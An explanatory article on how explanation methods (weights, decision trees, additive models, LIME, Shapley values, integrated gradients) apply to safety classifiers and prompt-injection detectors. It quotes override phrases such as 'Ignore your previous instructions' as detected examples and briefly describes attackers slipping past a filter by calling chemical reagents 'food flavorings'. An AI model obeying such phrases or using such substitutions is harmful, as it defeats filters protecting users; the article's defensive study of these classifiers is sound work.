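# Explaining Safety Classifiers: What Explanation Methods Can and Cannot Show About a Learned Danger Predictor

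## What is a safety classifier, and what should an explanation of one tell us?

A safety classifier is a learned model that takes an input and returns either a score for how dangerous it is or a label, safe or unsafe. The input can be a user's prompt to a chatbot, the chatbot's reply, an action that a software agent is about to take, or a robot's physical situation. Companies that run large language models use these classifiers as filters and block whatever scores too high. The simplest classifiers have one weight for each word in a vocabulary, and the largest have billions of parameters.

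Developers train these models on labelled examples instead of writing rules, so nobody can look up why a given prompt scored 0.8. Explanation methods are meant to recover the reason. Their output may be a list of words with numbers attached, a heat map over the text, or a sentence in plain English. How much anyone can conclude from this output depends on the kind of classifier and, more than people tend to notice, on the question they want to answer.

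### Five kinds of classifier

The simplest kind counts words. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained one to detect prompt injection, which is text that tries to override the instructions a developer has given to a language model. Its features are single words and pairs of adjacent words, weighted so that terms common to many prompts count for less (a scheme called TF-IDF). Logistic regression then multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds everything up with a constant, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

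$$\text{score} = \sigma(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A more advanced kind of classifier is a fine-tuned text encoder, a neural network that represents each word based on the words around it. It has already been trained on general text, and a developer trains it further on safe and unsafe examples. Meta's model card *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* describes two of these classifiers, with 22 million and 86 million parameters, which label a text "benign" or "malicious". Meta's documentation page *Llama Prompt Guard 2* gives example scores of 0.001 for "Hello, world!" and 1.000 for a text that opens with "Ignore your previous instructions". The card defines "malicious" narrowly, as an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful, so a plain question about making a weapon would count as benign. "Danger" in a danger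 predictor means whatever the training labels recorded, and an explanation of the score explains danger only in that sense.

A probe is a small classifier, often just a logistic regression, that takes the internal activations of a larger model as its features. A language model computes a long vector of activations for each token (a word or a piece of one). The simplest probe takes the dot product of each vector with a learned weight vector, averages the results over the prompt, and applies σ as above. This adds very little computation because the language model computes the activations anyway. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. We can inspect a linear probe's weights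 as easily as the word counter's, but each weight applies to a coordinate of an activation vector, which, unlike a word, has no dictionary definition.

A guard model in the fuller sense is a language model fine-tuned to screen prompts or responses. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and put it behind a linear probe, which scored every exchange and sent about 5.5% to the guard model. Openly available guard models are often larger than the encoders. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) includes Llama Guard 3 at 1 and 8 billion parameters and WildGuard at 7 billion in its comparison.

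Some danger predictors do not use text. One could take a robot's speed and its distance from the nearest person and return the risk of a collision. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, Zhang and Guo (2022) built a predictor for simulated robots that estimates the probability that taking a given action in a given physical state leads to an unsafe state. They could label a trajectory unsafe if it included a crash, but they could not label a state and action safe, because no record can show that they would never lead to a crash. So they trained a classifier F to distinguish the steps of unsafe trajectories from steps drawn from all trajectories, and calculated the risk as F/(1 − F). An explanation of F would therefore describe how the run-up to an accident differs from average behaviour, which is slightly different from how danger differs from safety.

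### Scores, thresholds and errors

A score becomes a decision when someone picks a threshold and flags everything above it. Suppose a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 screens 1,000 prompts, 100 of which are dangerous.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of dangerous inputs that the classifier flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are dangerous, 90 of 135, or about 67%. Many papers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.77 in this table.

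When dangerous prompts are rare, a classifier with a 5% false positive rate flags mostly harmless prompts. If 100,000 prompts contain the same 100 dangerous ones, the classifier still catches 90 of them, but it also flags 4,995 harmless prompts. Deployers therefore keep the false positive rate far lower. In one test, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that a classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of a month's production traffic.

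Raising the threshold lowers both recall and the false positive rate. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or just AUC) summarises this trade-off in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous input scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. But it gives equal weight to thresholds that nobody would use, so classifiers with similar AUCs can perform very differently at a practical threshold. On Meta's own private English benchmark, the first version of Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.987, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of benign prompts it caught only 21.2% of attacks. The larger second version has an AUC of 0.998 and catches 97.5% at the same false positive rate.

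A score also need not behave like a probability, even if it lies between 0 and 1. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the same encoder five times, changing only the random seed, and for each copy chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on validation data. The five thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. Four of the copies would flag a prompt that scored 0.5, and the fifth would let it through. An explanation of why the filter blocked a prompt must therefore cover the threshold as well as the score.

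### A toy classifier

Real classifiers are too big to check by hand, so it helps to have one that isn't. Let K be 1 if a prompt contains the word "kill" and 0 otherwise. Let P be 1 if it contains a computing word such as "process" and 0 otherwise. The classifier is

$$\text{risk} = 0.1 + 0.7K - 0.6KP$$

and only four combinations of K and P are possible, so a short table covers everything it can do.

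| "kill" (K) | computing word (P) | risk | example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | How do I bake bread? |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | How do I kill a person? |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | How do I start a Python process? |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | How do I kill a Python process? |

The input to explain is the last one, "How do I kill a Python process?", which scored 0.2. The contrast between killing a process and killing a person comes from *XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a test suite of 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones, with 200 unsafe prompts as contrasts. "Kill" is the standard example in this literature because it appears in both safe and dangerous prompts.

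### Three questions that explanations blur

*What did this score depend on?* This question concerns a single input. Removing "process" from the example prompt raises the toy score from 0.2 to 0.8, while removing "kill" instead lowers it to 0.1. The score therefore depends on both words. Dividing the credit between them is hard because "kill" adds 0.7 when no computing word is present but only 0.1 when one is.

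*What does the classifier depend on in general?* This question is about the whole function, so one prompt is not enough to answer it. The table shows that a computing word changes nothing unless the prompt contains "kill", but someone who studied only the example might conclude that computing words make any prompt look safer.

For a real guard model, people have to infer the general pattern from many inputs. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) does this with harmless prompts that contain words typical of prompt injection. Granite, a guard model from IBM, wrongly flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three. Llama Guard 4 flagged none of the prompts with one or two trigger words and 2.65% of those with three. This is decent evidence that Granite's score depends on such words. The evidence is weaker for Llama Guard 4, because 2.65% is only three prompts. For both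 models, the prompts with three trigger words may also differ from the others in other ways. A controlled edit, which changes one feature and holds the rest fixed, would give stronger evidence.

*Will that dependence hold on new data?* Suppose the toy classifier's training data came from a programming forum, where "process" nearly always refers to software. If the classifier is then used by the general public, somebody will ask how to kill a witness in the process of a robbery. K and P are both 1, so the score is 0.2 and the classifier allows the prompt. The description of what the classifier depends on was correct, but the classifier still failed because "process" no longer reliably referred to software.

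Shire and Kim measured such a failure in a detector that had an F1 above 0.98 on held-out data from the same sources as its training set, but flagged roughly a third of a set of harmless, security-related prompts drawn from public collections. They chose those prompts as a stress test, so the figure does not estimate the error rate in ordinary use. None of the three detectors they trained had a threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or above and the false positive rate on these prompts at 10% or below. They then added harmless prompts with attack-like wording to the training data of the two neural detectors. False positives nearly vanished on test prompts written in a similar style, but largely remained on the prompts from public collections. Testing only on the similar prompts would have wrongly suggested that the detectors had stopped relying on suspicious wording. Prompt length can cause similar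 failures, as Kramár and colleagues found when probes trained on short prompts failed to generalise to long ones.

### Predicting danger, using a feature, causing danger

Much of the confusion about explanations comes from sliding between three claims about a feature such as the word "kill".

"The feature predicts danger" is a claim about data. It needs no classifier, only counts. Islam and Surdeanu compute a score of this type for every word in their training set, from the number of times it occurs in safe and unsafe contexts:

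$$\frac{|c^{\text{safe}} - c^{\text{unsafe}}|}{c^{\text{safe}} + c^{\text{unsafe}}}$$

Islam and Surdeanu score a word by subtracting its count in safe contexts from its count in unsafe ones, then dividing by the total, with a tiny constant added to avoid dividing by zero. If "kill" occurred 90 times in unsafe contexts and 10 times in safe ones, its score would be 0.8. The score describes the training set, and a different training set would give a different score. Islam and Surdeanu switch the signal off for words whose meaning in context goes against their usual one, such as "kill" in "How to kill a computer process?"

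A classifier uses a feature if changing that feature, while holding the rest of the input fixed, changes the score for at least some inputs. A feature can predict danger without the classifier using it. For example, dangerous prompts may well be longer than harmless ones on average, but the toy classifier has no access to length. A classifier can also keep using a word that no longer predicts danger in the traffic it now screens.

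"The feature causes danger" is a claim about the world. Replacing "kill" with "murder" in a request for help with a killing lowers the toy score from 0.8 to 0.1, but the request is just as dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who deliberately made a similar substitution, having a model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings" while the chemistry stayed the same. In the physical case, all three claims can be true of the same feature, since a robot's speed may predict a harmful collision, change the predictor's score, and make the collision worse. This is seldom so with text, because words are mostly evidence of what a person wants.

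A shortcut is a feature for which the first two claims hold and the third fails. In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt, flatly refused 38% of Röttger and colleagues' safe prompts. They blamed a shortcut they called "lexical overfitting". Newer guards can do much better. For example, *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its guard wrongly flags 4.80% of the same prompts. The low rate suggests that most of the guard's verdicts on these prompts are correct, but it doesn't show which features produced them.

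### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the two standard criteria for an explanation. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. It can meet one criterion without meeting the other.

The toy score of 0.2 could be explained in two ways. One explanation is "The user wants to stop a running program, which harms nobody." Another is "The score starts at 0.1, the word 'kill' adds 0.7, and a computing word alongside it takes away 0.6." Most people would prefer the first, and it correctly explains why the prompt is harmless, but it is false as an account of the classifier because nothing in the formula represents users, programs or harm. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu that distinguishes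 how a model reached its decision from the correct argument for the right answer. A reviewer who confused the two and accepted the first explanation would expect the classifier to flag the question about the witness and the robbery, while a reviewer who had the second would see that the classifier would miss it.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need an explanation. They imagine a heat map that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon trust the model more when the map looks sensible, and they make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. They think the worst case may be a plausible but unfaithful explanation given to someone with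 power over others, such as a judge who believes the reasons attached to a model's forecast of reoffending.

They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information and will always be wrong on some input. It is more useful to know how faithful a method is, for which model and over which range of inputs. For the toy classifier, anyone can check this by comparing an explanation with the formula. A guard model with eight billion parameters has a formula too, but nobody can read it, so researchers use indirect tests. Those tests rest on different assumptions, and according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), their conclusions can vary by task or model.

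## What can be read directly from a simple classifier?

Some classifiers, typically logistic regressions, decision trees and additive models, are small enough that their formula serves as the explanation. Reading the formula correctly takes more care than people expect, and even a correct reading doesn't show whether the classifier relies on the right things.

### Weights

A logistic regression is easiest to read in terms of odds. A score of p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. Taking the logarithm undoes σ and leaves a plain sum:

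$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

Each feature adds its weight times its value to the log-odds, so if a feature with weight w rises by 1 and nothing else changes, the odds are multiplied by e^w. For a weight of 2, that factor is about 7.4 in any prompt. The effect on the score depends on the starting score. The same factor raises a score of 0.5 to 0.88, but a score of 0.01 to only 0.07.

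The size of a weight means little without the units of its feature. If someone converts a collision predictor's distance input from metres to centimetres, an equivalent model has a distance weight 100 times smaller and gives the same scores.

Editing a prompt rarely changes just one word feature. In a detector that also counts word pairs, deleting "system" from "system prompt" deletes the pair as well. Most TF-IDF software also scales each prompt's feature vector to a fixed length, so deleting one word raises the values of the remaining features. The weights are still exact, but finding the score without a given word requires recalculating it.

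### The words behind a prompt-injection detector

Shire and Kim inspected the weights of their word-counting detector. Among words related to security and instructions, "tool" had the highest weight (5.88), followed by "internal" (5.83), "disregard" (5.18), "system" (5.11) and "guidelines" (5.03). "Concealed" (4.49) and "hidden" (4.06) had slightly lower weights.

Shire and Kim left generic words such as "and", "the" and "you" out of this list, although those words had the highest weights in the detector. The weights alone don't explain why these words ranked so high. Perhaps the attacks in the training data were longer, or addressed the model directly more often. Someone who reads only the filtered list will think the detector more sensible than it is.

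Shire and Kim then looked for the security words in the 872 harmless prompts from public collections in their stress test. Terms for overriding instructions appeared in 198 of them (22.7%), and terms that refer to systems, tools or context appeared in 342 (39.2%). The detector wrongly flagged 46.2% of the 872. The overlap in vocabulary is a plausible cause, but the word counts don't separate the flagged prompts from the rest. With a linear model, anyone who has the weights can easily check this by multiplying them by a flagged prompt's feature values and listing the features that pushed it over the threshold.

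The detector would block two harmless prompts about a legal research tool, because both scored above its tuned threshold of 0.518. One asks why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky in such a tool, and it scored 0.717. The other asks for help writing a system prompt that would make the tool resist role-hijacking. It scored higher, at 0.850, even though it contains no override phrase. Both prompts contain "system" and "tool", and "tool" here means software for lawyers. About 10% of the attacks in the dataset hid their text in tool calls, which may be why "tool" tops the filtered list.

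An untrained detector made similar mistakes. Shire and Kim wrote a fixed set of keyword patterns that caught only 3.5% of the attacks in their ordinary test data but flagged 22.9% of the full stress set, which adds 600 harmless prompts written for the benchmark to the 872 public ones. So the vocabulary of security questions can cause false alarms even in a detector that has not been trained.

Shire and Kim say that the weights show a mechanism only for the linear model. They hypothesize, but have not tested, that their two neural detectors, which often gave harmless security prompts scores near 1, rely on similar words. The mechanisms may not be identical, because the word-counting detector flagged more of the public prompts (46.2%) than of the purpose-written ones (33.2%), while the stronger neural detector flagged 31.4% of the public prompts and 48.1% of the purpose-written ones.

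### Paths through a decision tree

A decision tree applies one test after another until it reaches a leaf, which holds a score or a label. The toy classifier can be written as a tree that tests for "kill" and then, only if that word is present, for a computing word. The entire computation for "How do I kill a Python process?" is the path "contains 'kill', contains a computing word, score 0.2".

A tree that tests for the computing word first and "kill" second can give exactly the same scores. For "How do I bake bread?", that tree checks both words, whereas the original checks only "kill". Being tested first is therefore weak evidence that a feature matters most.

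Anyone who has the tree can work out the score of any prompt. An attribution contains less information. One common method gives "kill" +0.4 and "process" −0.3 for the Python prompt, which correctly adds up to the rise from 0.1 to 0.2. But a different classifier, which scored killing a person at 0.9 and starting a process at 0.2, would get the same two numbers. An attribution is therefore a summary that many classifiers share, and nobody can recover the computation from it.

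*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Pranger and colleagues, 2025) uses trees to explain a shield, a component that blocks an agent's actions when they are too risky. A shield is usually a large lookup table that lists the permitted actions for every state, which is precise but almost useless to a person. Rieder and colleagues used a model of the environment that gives the probability of each outcome of each action. They calculated an action's risk as the probability of a safety violation if the agent takes that action and then always picks the safest one available. They then sorted the states into four categories by comparing these risks with a threshold.

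| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Safe | Every action is at or below the risk threshold |
| Critical | Some actions are at or below the threshold and others are above it |
| Dangerous | Every action is above the threshold, but no violation has happened yet |
| Unsafe | A violation has already happened |

In one example, an agent is 4 metres from an obstacle and an operator wants to know why it is not allowed to keep its speed. The top-level tree labels the state critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. Another tree, used for critical states, allows only braking because the distance is below 5 metres. The operator can also see that keeping speed would bring the agent to within 2 metres of the obstacle, where even braking would end in a collision within two steps.

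Rieder and colleagues grew the top-level tree until every leaf held states from a single category, so it reproduces the calculated categories without error. In a simulated two-lane highway where the car could change speed, the shield's lookup table had 3,553 entries and the top-level tree had 9 nodes. The trees for individual actions were larger, with an average of 33 nodes and a maximum of 81. Much of the compactness came from hand-designed features, such as the distance that would remain if the car accelerated. Operators may well understand these trees better than the table, but Rieder and colleagues measured readability by counting nodes and did not run a user study.

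The trees represent the shield exactly, but the shield is only as good as the environment model it relies on. In a three-lane simulation, the agent still crashed a few times during shielded training because that model was slightly wrong. Rieder and colleagues could check their tree against every state in a finite list. There is usually no such list when a small tree is fitted to imitate a neural network that learned to predict danger from examples, so the tree may be wrong about inputs that nobody tried.

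### Curves, and the asthma patients

A logistic regression assumes that each extra unit of a feature has the same effect on the log-odds. An additive model drops that assumption and gives each feature a curve:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

To score a case using a model with one curve per feature, a reader finds each feature's value on the horizontal axis, takes the height of its curve there, and adds up the heights. A collision predictor's curve for distance might be steep below 2 metres and flat beyond 10, which a single weight could not express. Only differences in height along a curve are meaningful, because raising one curve by 1 and lowering another by 1 does not change any score. Software therefore usually centres each curve on zero.

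A plain additive model cannot reproduce the toy classifier, because the effect of "kill" in that classifier depends on whether a computing word is present. Some additive models also include terms for pairs of features, which people can read as heat maps. Terms for three or more features would be much harder to draw.

The best-known case of reading a simple classifier directly comes from medicine. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a system that learned readable rules from the same data produced a rule that asthma *lowers* the risk of death.

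The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals tended to send pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other patients. The researchers decided not to use the neural network, since it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody could see. Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) with an additive model that included terms for pairs of features. It was about as accurate as the opaque models they compared it with, and its asthma term again lowered the predicted risk.

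The model was right about patients who receive the usual care, but using it to send asthmatic patients home would have taken away the care that made the prediction true. The curve shows the relation, but a reader needs to know how hospitals treat asthma to see why acting on it would be dangerous. A collision predictor could go wrong in the same way. If robots slow down whenever people are close, accident records may show fewer harmful collisions near people, and a model trained on those records may treat a nearby person as a sign of safety.

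Because the model is a sum, an expert can set the asthma term to zero without changing the other terms. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining is less dependable, because the new model can use other features, such as a related diagnosis, that may carry part of the same information.

### Features that carry the same information

Correlated features make a classifier's weights hard to interpret even when no feature is removed. For example, if "ignore" and "previous" always occur together in a detector's training data, logistic regressions that divide the weight differently between the two words could fit that data equally well.

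| Weights for "ignore" and "previous" | Added to log-odds if both occur | Added if only "previous" occurs | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 0 | "ignore" first |
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 2 | "previous" first |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | tie |

All three models give identical scores to every training prompt, so the training data give no reason to choose one over another. Each pair of weights is still an exact description of its own model. The models' scores differ on a prompt about a previous landlord, as their weights correctly predict. But the weights cannot show whether "ignore" is better evidence of an attack than "previous".

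The training procedure determines which of the three models results. Many logistic regressions, including Shire and Kim's, are trained with a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 4 for the lopsided models and 2 for the even one, so training picks the even split. A penalty on the absolute weights would be 2 for all three, and the result would depend on details of the fitting algorithm. The squared penalty leaves only one best solution, which is why Shire and Kim got identical weights from five random seeds. Those matching weights are some reassurance that the software works consistently, but they are not evidence that two words matter equally.

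Other models change from run to run. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that if retrained models disagree about the order of some pair of features, no ranking of the features can be faithful, stable and complete. A ranking is faithful if it matches a given model's importance numbers, stable if it is the same for every retrained model, and complete if it orders every pair. (This sense of "faithful" is narrower than the usual one, because it doesn't require the importance numbers to match the model's computation.) For the proof, suppose one model puts "ignore" above "previous" and another reverses them. A complete ranking must put one word above the other, and a stable ranking must use the same order for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable contradicts one of the models.

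Caraker and colleagues measured how often retrained models disagree about which features matter more, using 77 public datasets, almost all of them benchmark tables rather than text. On each dataset they trained 20 models with different random seeds, each made of many small decision trees. They measured a feature's importance by its average absolute SHAP value, where SHAP splits each of a model's scores among the features. They called a pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 unstable if more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20) disagreed with the majority about which feature was more important.

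At least one such pair appeared in 52 of the 77 datasets, or 68%. The survey didn't measure how often the most important feature changes on retraining, although the paper's introduction describes the 68% that way. An unstable pair could be anywhere in the ranking, including among features that hardly matter. The share of datasets with an unstable pair was 35% for those with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. Some of that gap is expected because datasets with more features have more pairs, and one unstable pair is enough for a dataset to be counted.

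A simulation in the same paper tests the claim about top features more directly. Caraker and colleagues generated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income features and trained 25 models on them. Of 6,602 rejected applicants, 43.2% would have received a different main reason depending on which model the lender used. Because the data were synthetic and built to have correlated features, this figure shows how severe the problem can be but is weak evidence about typical lending. The reason a user gets for why a filter blocked a prompt could also depend on which model the filter used.

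Feature rankings flip when features are both correlated and similar in importance. Correlation alone was not enough in a set of real loans, where an applicant's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order never flipped because age contributed about three times as much as credit history.

Fixing the random seed only hides the instability. When Caraker and colleagues removed all randomness from training, 50 models trained on a breast cancer dataset ranked the features identically. When they kept the seed fixed but trained each model on a different 80% of the rows, the order of 45 of the 435 feature pairs became unstable. A developer who retrains a filter on fresh data every month should expect similar instability.

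The evidence for text classifiers is more limited. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned a small text encoder five times and ranked words by attention, a quantity inside the model that is a debatable measure of importance. The order was unstable for 14.5% of adjacent word pairs. They call this result preliminary.

### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues propose training many models, computing each feature's importance in every one, and averaging the results. If the models are independent, the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of models. In synthetic data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models cut the rate of flips within correlated groups from 18.7% to 3.7%.

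Some pairs of features need far more models. In the breast cancer data, the largest perimeter and largest area of a patient's cell nuclei had a correlation of 0.98. Their order flipped 44.8% of the time with one model and 29.8% of the time with averages of 25. Caraker and colleagues report no flips with averages of 50, but they had only 50 models in total. If they drew models without repetition, every average used the same 50 models, so the order could not flip. According to their formula, reducing this pair's flip rate to 5% would take about 120 models.

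Averaging over retrained detectors gives a dependable order for features that really differ in importance, and it reports a tie for pairs that are too close to rank. However, the average does not describe any particular model. Suppose the deployed detector has a weight of 2 for "ignore" and 0 for "previous", while the average is 1 for each. The average suggests that "previous" raises the score of the question about the landlord, but in the deployed detector it adds nothing.

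Someone who needs to know why this filter blocked this prompt should therefore read the deployed model's own weights, and can confirm the reading with a controlled edit. The average across models is more useful to a developer who wants to know what detectors trained this way tend to rely on. Caraker and colleagues likewise advise people debugging a deployed model to report its own values and flag unstable pairs. They also suggest reporting a total for each correlated group. In the example, "ignore" and "previous" together add 2 to the log-odds in all three models, however the weight is divided between them.

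## Which parts of the input produced this score?

Nobody can read the formula of a fine-tuned encoder or a guard model, so people usually explain a prompt's score by computing an attribution, which gives each word a number for its share of the score. The four common methods are leave-one-out, LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients. They can give the same word in the same prompt quite different numbers without any of them being wrong, and working all four by hand is the easiest way to see why.

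The prompt is again "How do I kill a Python process?", which scored 0.2 under the toy formula 0.1 + 0.7K − 0.6KP. Only "kill" (K) and "process" (P) affect the score, so we only need to assign numbers to those two words.

### Leave-one-out

Delete one word, score the prompt again, and subtract:

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without word } i)$$

Deleting "kill" lowers the toy score by 0.1 and deleting "process" raises it by 0.6, so the two words get +0.1 and −0.6.

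The method needs nothing except the classifier's scores, and a 20-word prompt takes 21 runs. It suits someone who wants to know what would happen if one word went and everything else stayed. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applied the same idea to phrases, to single coordinates of word vectors and to units inside a network. For a general measure of importance, the effect has to be averaged over many inputs. *Sequential Interpretability* (2020) writes out the average as

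$$I(d) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E}\frac{S(e) - S(e, \neg d)}{S(e)}$$

where E is a set of inputs, S(e) is the negative log-probability that the model gives the correct label for input e, and S(e, ¬d) is the same quantity after erasing part d.

Leave-one-out misses the effect of redundant words. For example, a different classifier might give 0.8 to any prompt containing "kill" or "murder" and 0.1 to all others. If a prompt contains both words, deleting either one leaves the score at 0.8, so leave-one-out assigns zero to each, even though deleting both would drop the score to 0.1.

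### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed deleting words in many random combinations and fitting a small linear model to the results. The procedure, called LIME, has four steps:

1. Make copies of the prompt with random words missing.
2. Score every copy with the classifier.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the scores from which words are present, and report its coefficients.

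The linear model g minimises

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

where D is the distance between copy z and the original prompt x, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues also cap the number of words that may get a coefficient, so that people can read the result.

The toy prompt has only four versions, so no random sampling is needed. Taking D as the number of deleted words gives these coefficients:

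| Width σ | "kill" | "process" |
|---|---|---|
| All four versions weighted equally | +0.40 | −0.30 |
| 2 | +0.32 | −0.38 |
| 1 | +0.14 | −0.56 |
| 0.5 | +0.10 | −0.60 |

With equal weights, LIME averages a word's effect over contexts. "Kill" adds 0.7 when "process" is absent and 0.1 when it is present, which averages to 0.4. As the neighbourhood narrows, the version with both words missing loses its weight and the coefficients approach the leave-one-out numbers, even though the classifier is the same in every row of the table.

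LIME therefore describes the straight line that best fits the classifier's scores near a prompt, under a chosen definition of "near". Sometimes no straight line fits well. With equal weights, the line predicts 0.35 for the toy prompt, whose real score is 0.2, and its predictions for the other three versions are also off by 0.15 each. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that one can show users this kind of error along with the coefficients, which seems worth doing every time.

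LIME also needs only the classifier's scores, but many of them. In 2016, explaining one prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. Explaining an image network's prediction took about ten minutes per picture.

In an early example, LIME exposed an apparent shortcut that a classifier's accuracy did not reveal. The classifier distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and was right on 94% of held-out examples, but LIME put weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

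### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought several attribution methods together around it under the name SHAP. Start from a *reference input*, here the empty prompt, and add the words one at a time, recording how much each one moves the score. Do this in every possible order and average:

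$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

F is the set of all n words, and f(S) is the score when only the words in S are present. The toy prompt's two words can be added in two orders. If "kill" is added first, it raises the score by 0.7, and "process" then lowers it by 0.6. If "process" is added first, it leaves the score unchanged, and "kill" then raises it by 0.1. Averaged over both orders, the contributions are +0.4 for "kill" and −0.3 for "process".

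These add up to +0.1, the difference between the empty prompt's score (0.1) and the actual score (0.2). Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. The leave-one-out numbers add up to −0.5, so they lack it. Shapley values also handle the redundant pair better, giving "kill" and "murder" +0.35 each.

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with local accuracy and two further properties. The first is that an absent feature gets zero. The second, consistency, is that a word's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the word contributes at least as much as before in every context. The theorem makes SHAP unique only after somebody has decided what "absent" means, and that decision can change all the numbers. It therefore does not show that SHAP is the correct attribution, although people sometimes cite it as if it did.

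Exact computation needs every subset of the words, which is 1,048,576 versions of a 20-word prompt. Lundberg and Lee found a way to estimate the values with LIME's regression by changing the weights. A version that keeps k of the n words gets the weight

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

For a 20-word prompt, this weight is 0.05 for a version with one word missing and about 0.000001 for a version with half the words missing. The full and empty prompts get infinite weight, so the line must pass through both scores. In the toy case, the line runs from 0.1 for the empty prompt to 0.2 for the full prompt, and the best fit under that constraint has coefficients of +0.4 and −0.3. The line therefore predicts the full prompt's real score of 0.2, whereas LIME predicted 0.35. Equal-weight LIME produced the same two coefficients only because the toy classifier is so small. The two methods can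 give different coefficients once three words interact.

Shapley values are the right choice for dividing the whole difference in score between a prompt and a reference among the parts of the prompt. Like LIME, they require only the classifier's scores.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast the score changes as a feature changes by a tiny amount. The gradient at the prompt itself can mislead, because a score that is already close to 1 barely responds to anything. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, instead add up the gradients along a straight path from a reference input x′ to the actual input x:

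$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the toy formula, the gradient is 0.7 − 0.6P for "kill" and −0.6K for "process". On the path from the empty prompt, K and P both equal α, so

$$IG_K = \int_0^1 (0.7 - 0.6\alpha)\,d\alpha = 0.4, \qquad IG_P = \int_0^1 (-0.6\alpha)\,d\alpha = -0.3$$

These match the Shapley values. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) lists the two requirements behind the design. If the input and the reference differ in one feature and get different scores, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. Two networks that give the same output for every input must also get the same attributions.

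Software approximates the integral with a sum over small steps. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), the method's inventors found that 20 to 300 steps bring the result within 5%. Twenty steps on the toy prompt, with the gradient taken at the end of each step, give +0.385 and −0.315. Both are within 5% of the exact values, but they add up to 0.07 instead of 0.1. Exact integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the two scores, so comparing the sum with that difference shows whether more steps are needed.

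The method takes longer on longer prompts only because the model itself runs more slowly on them. It needs gradients, so an outsider who can only send prompts to a guard model and read the scores can't use it. For text, the features in the formula are the coordinates of each word's embedding, the vector that represents the word. Researchers usually add up the attributions for a word's coordinates to get one number for the word.

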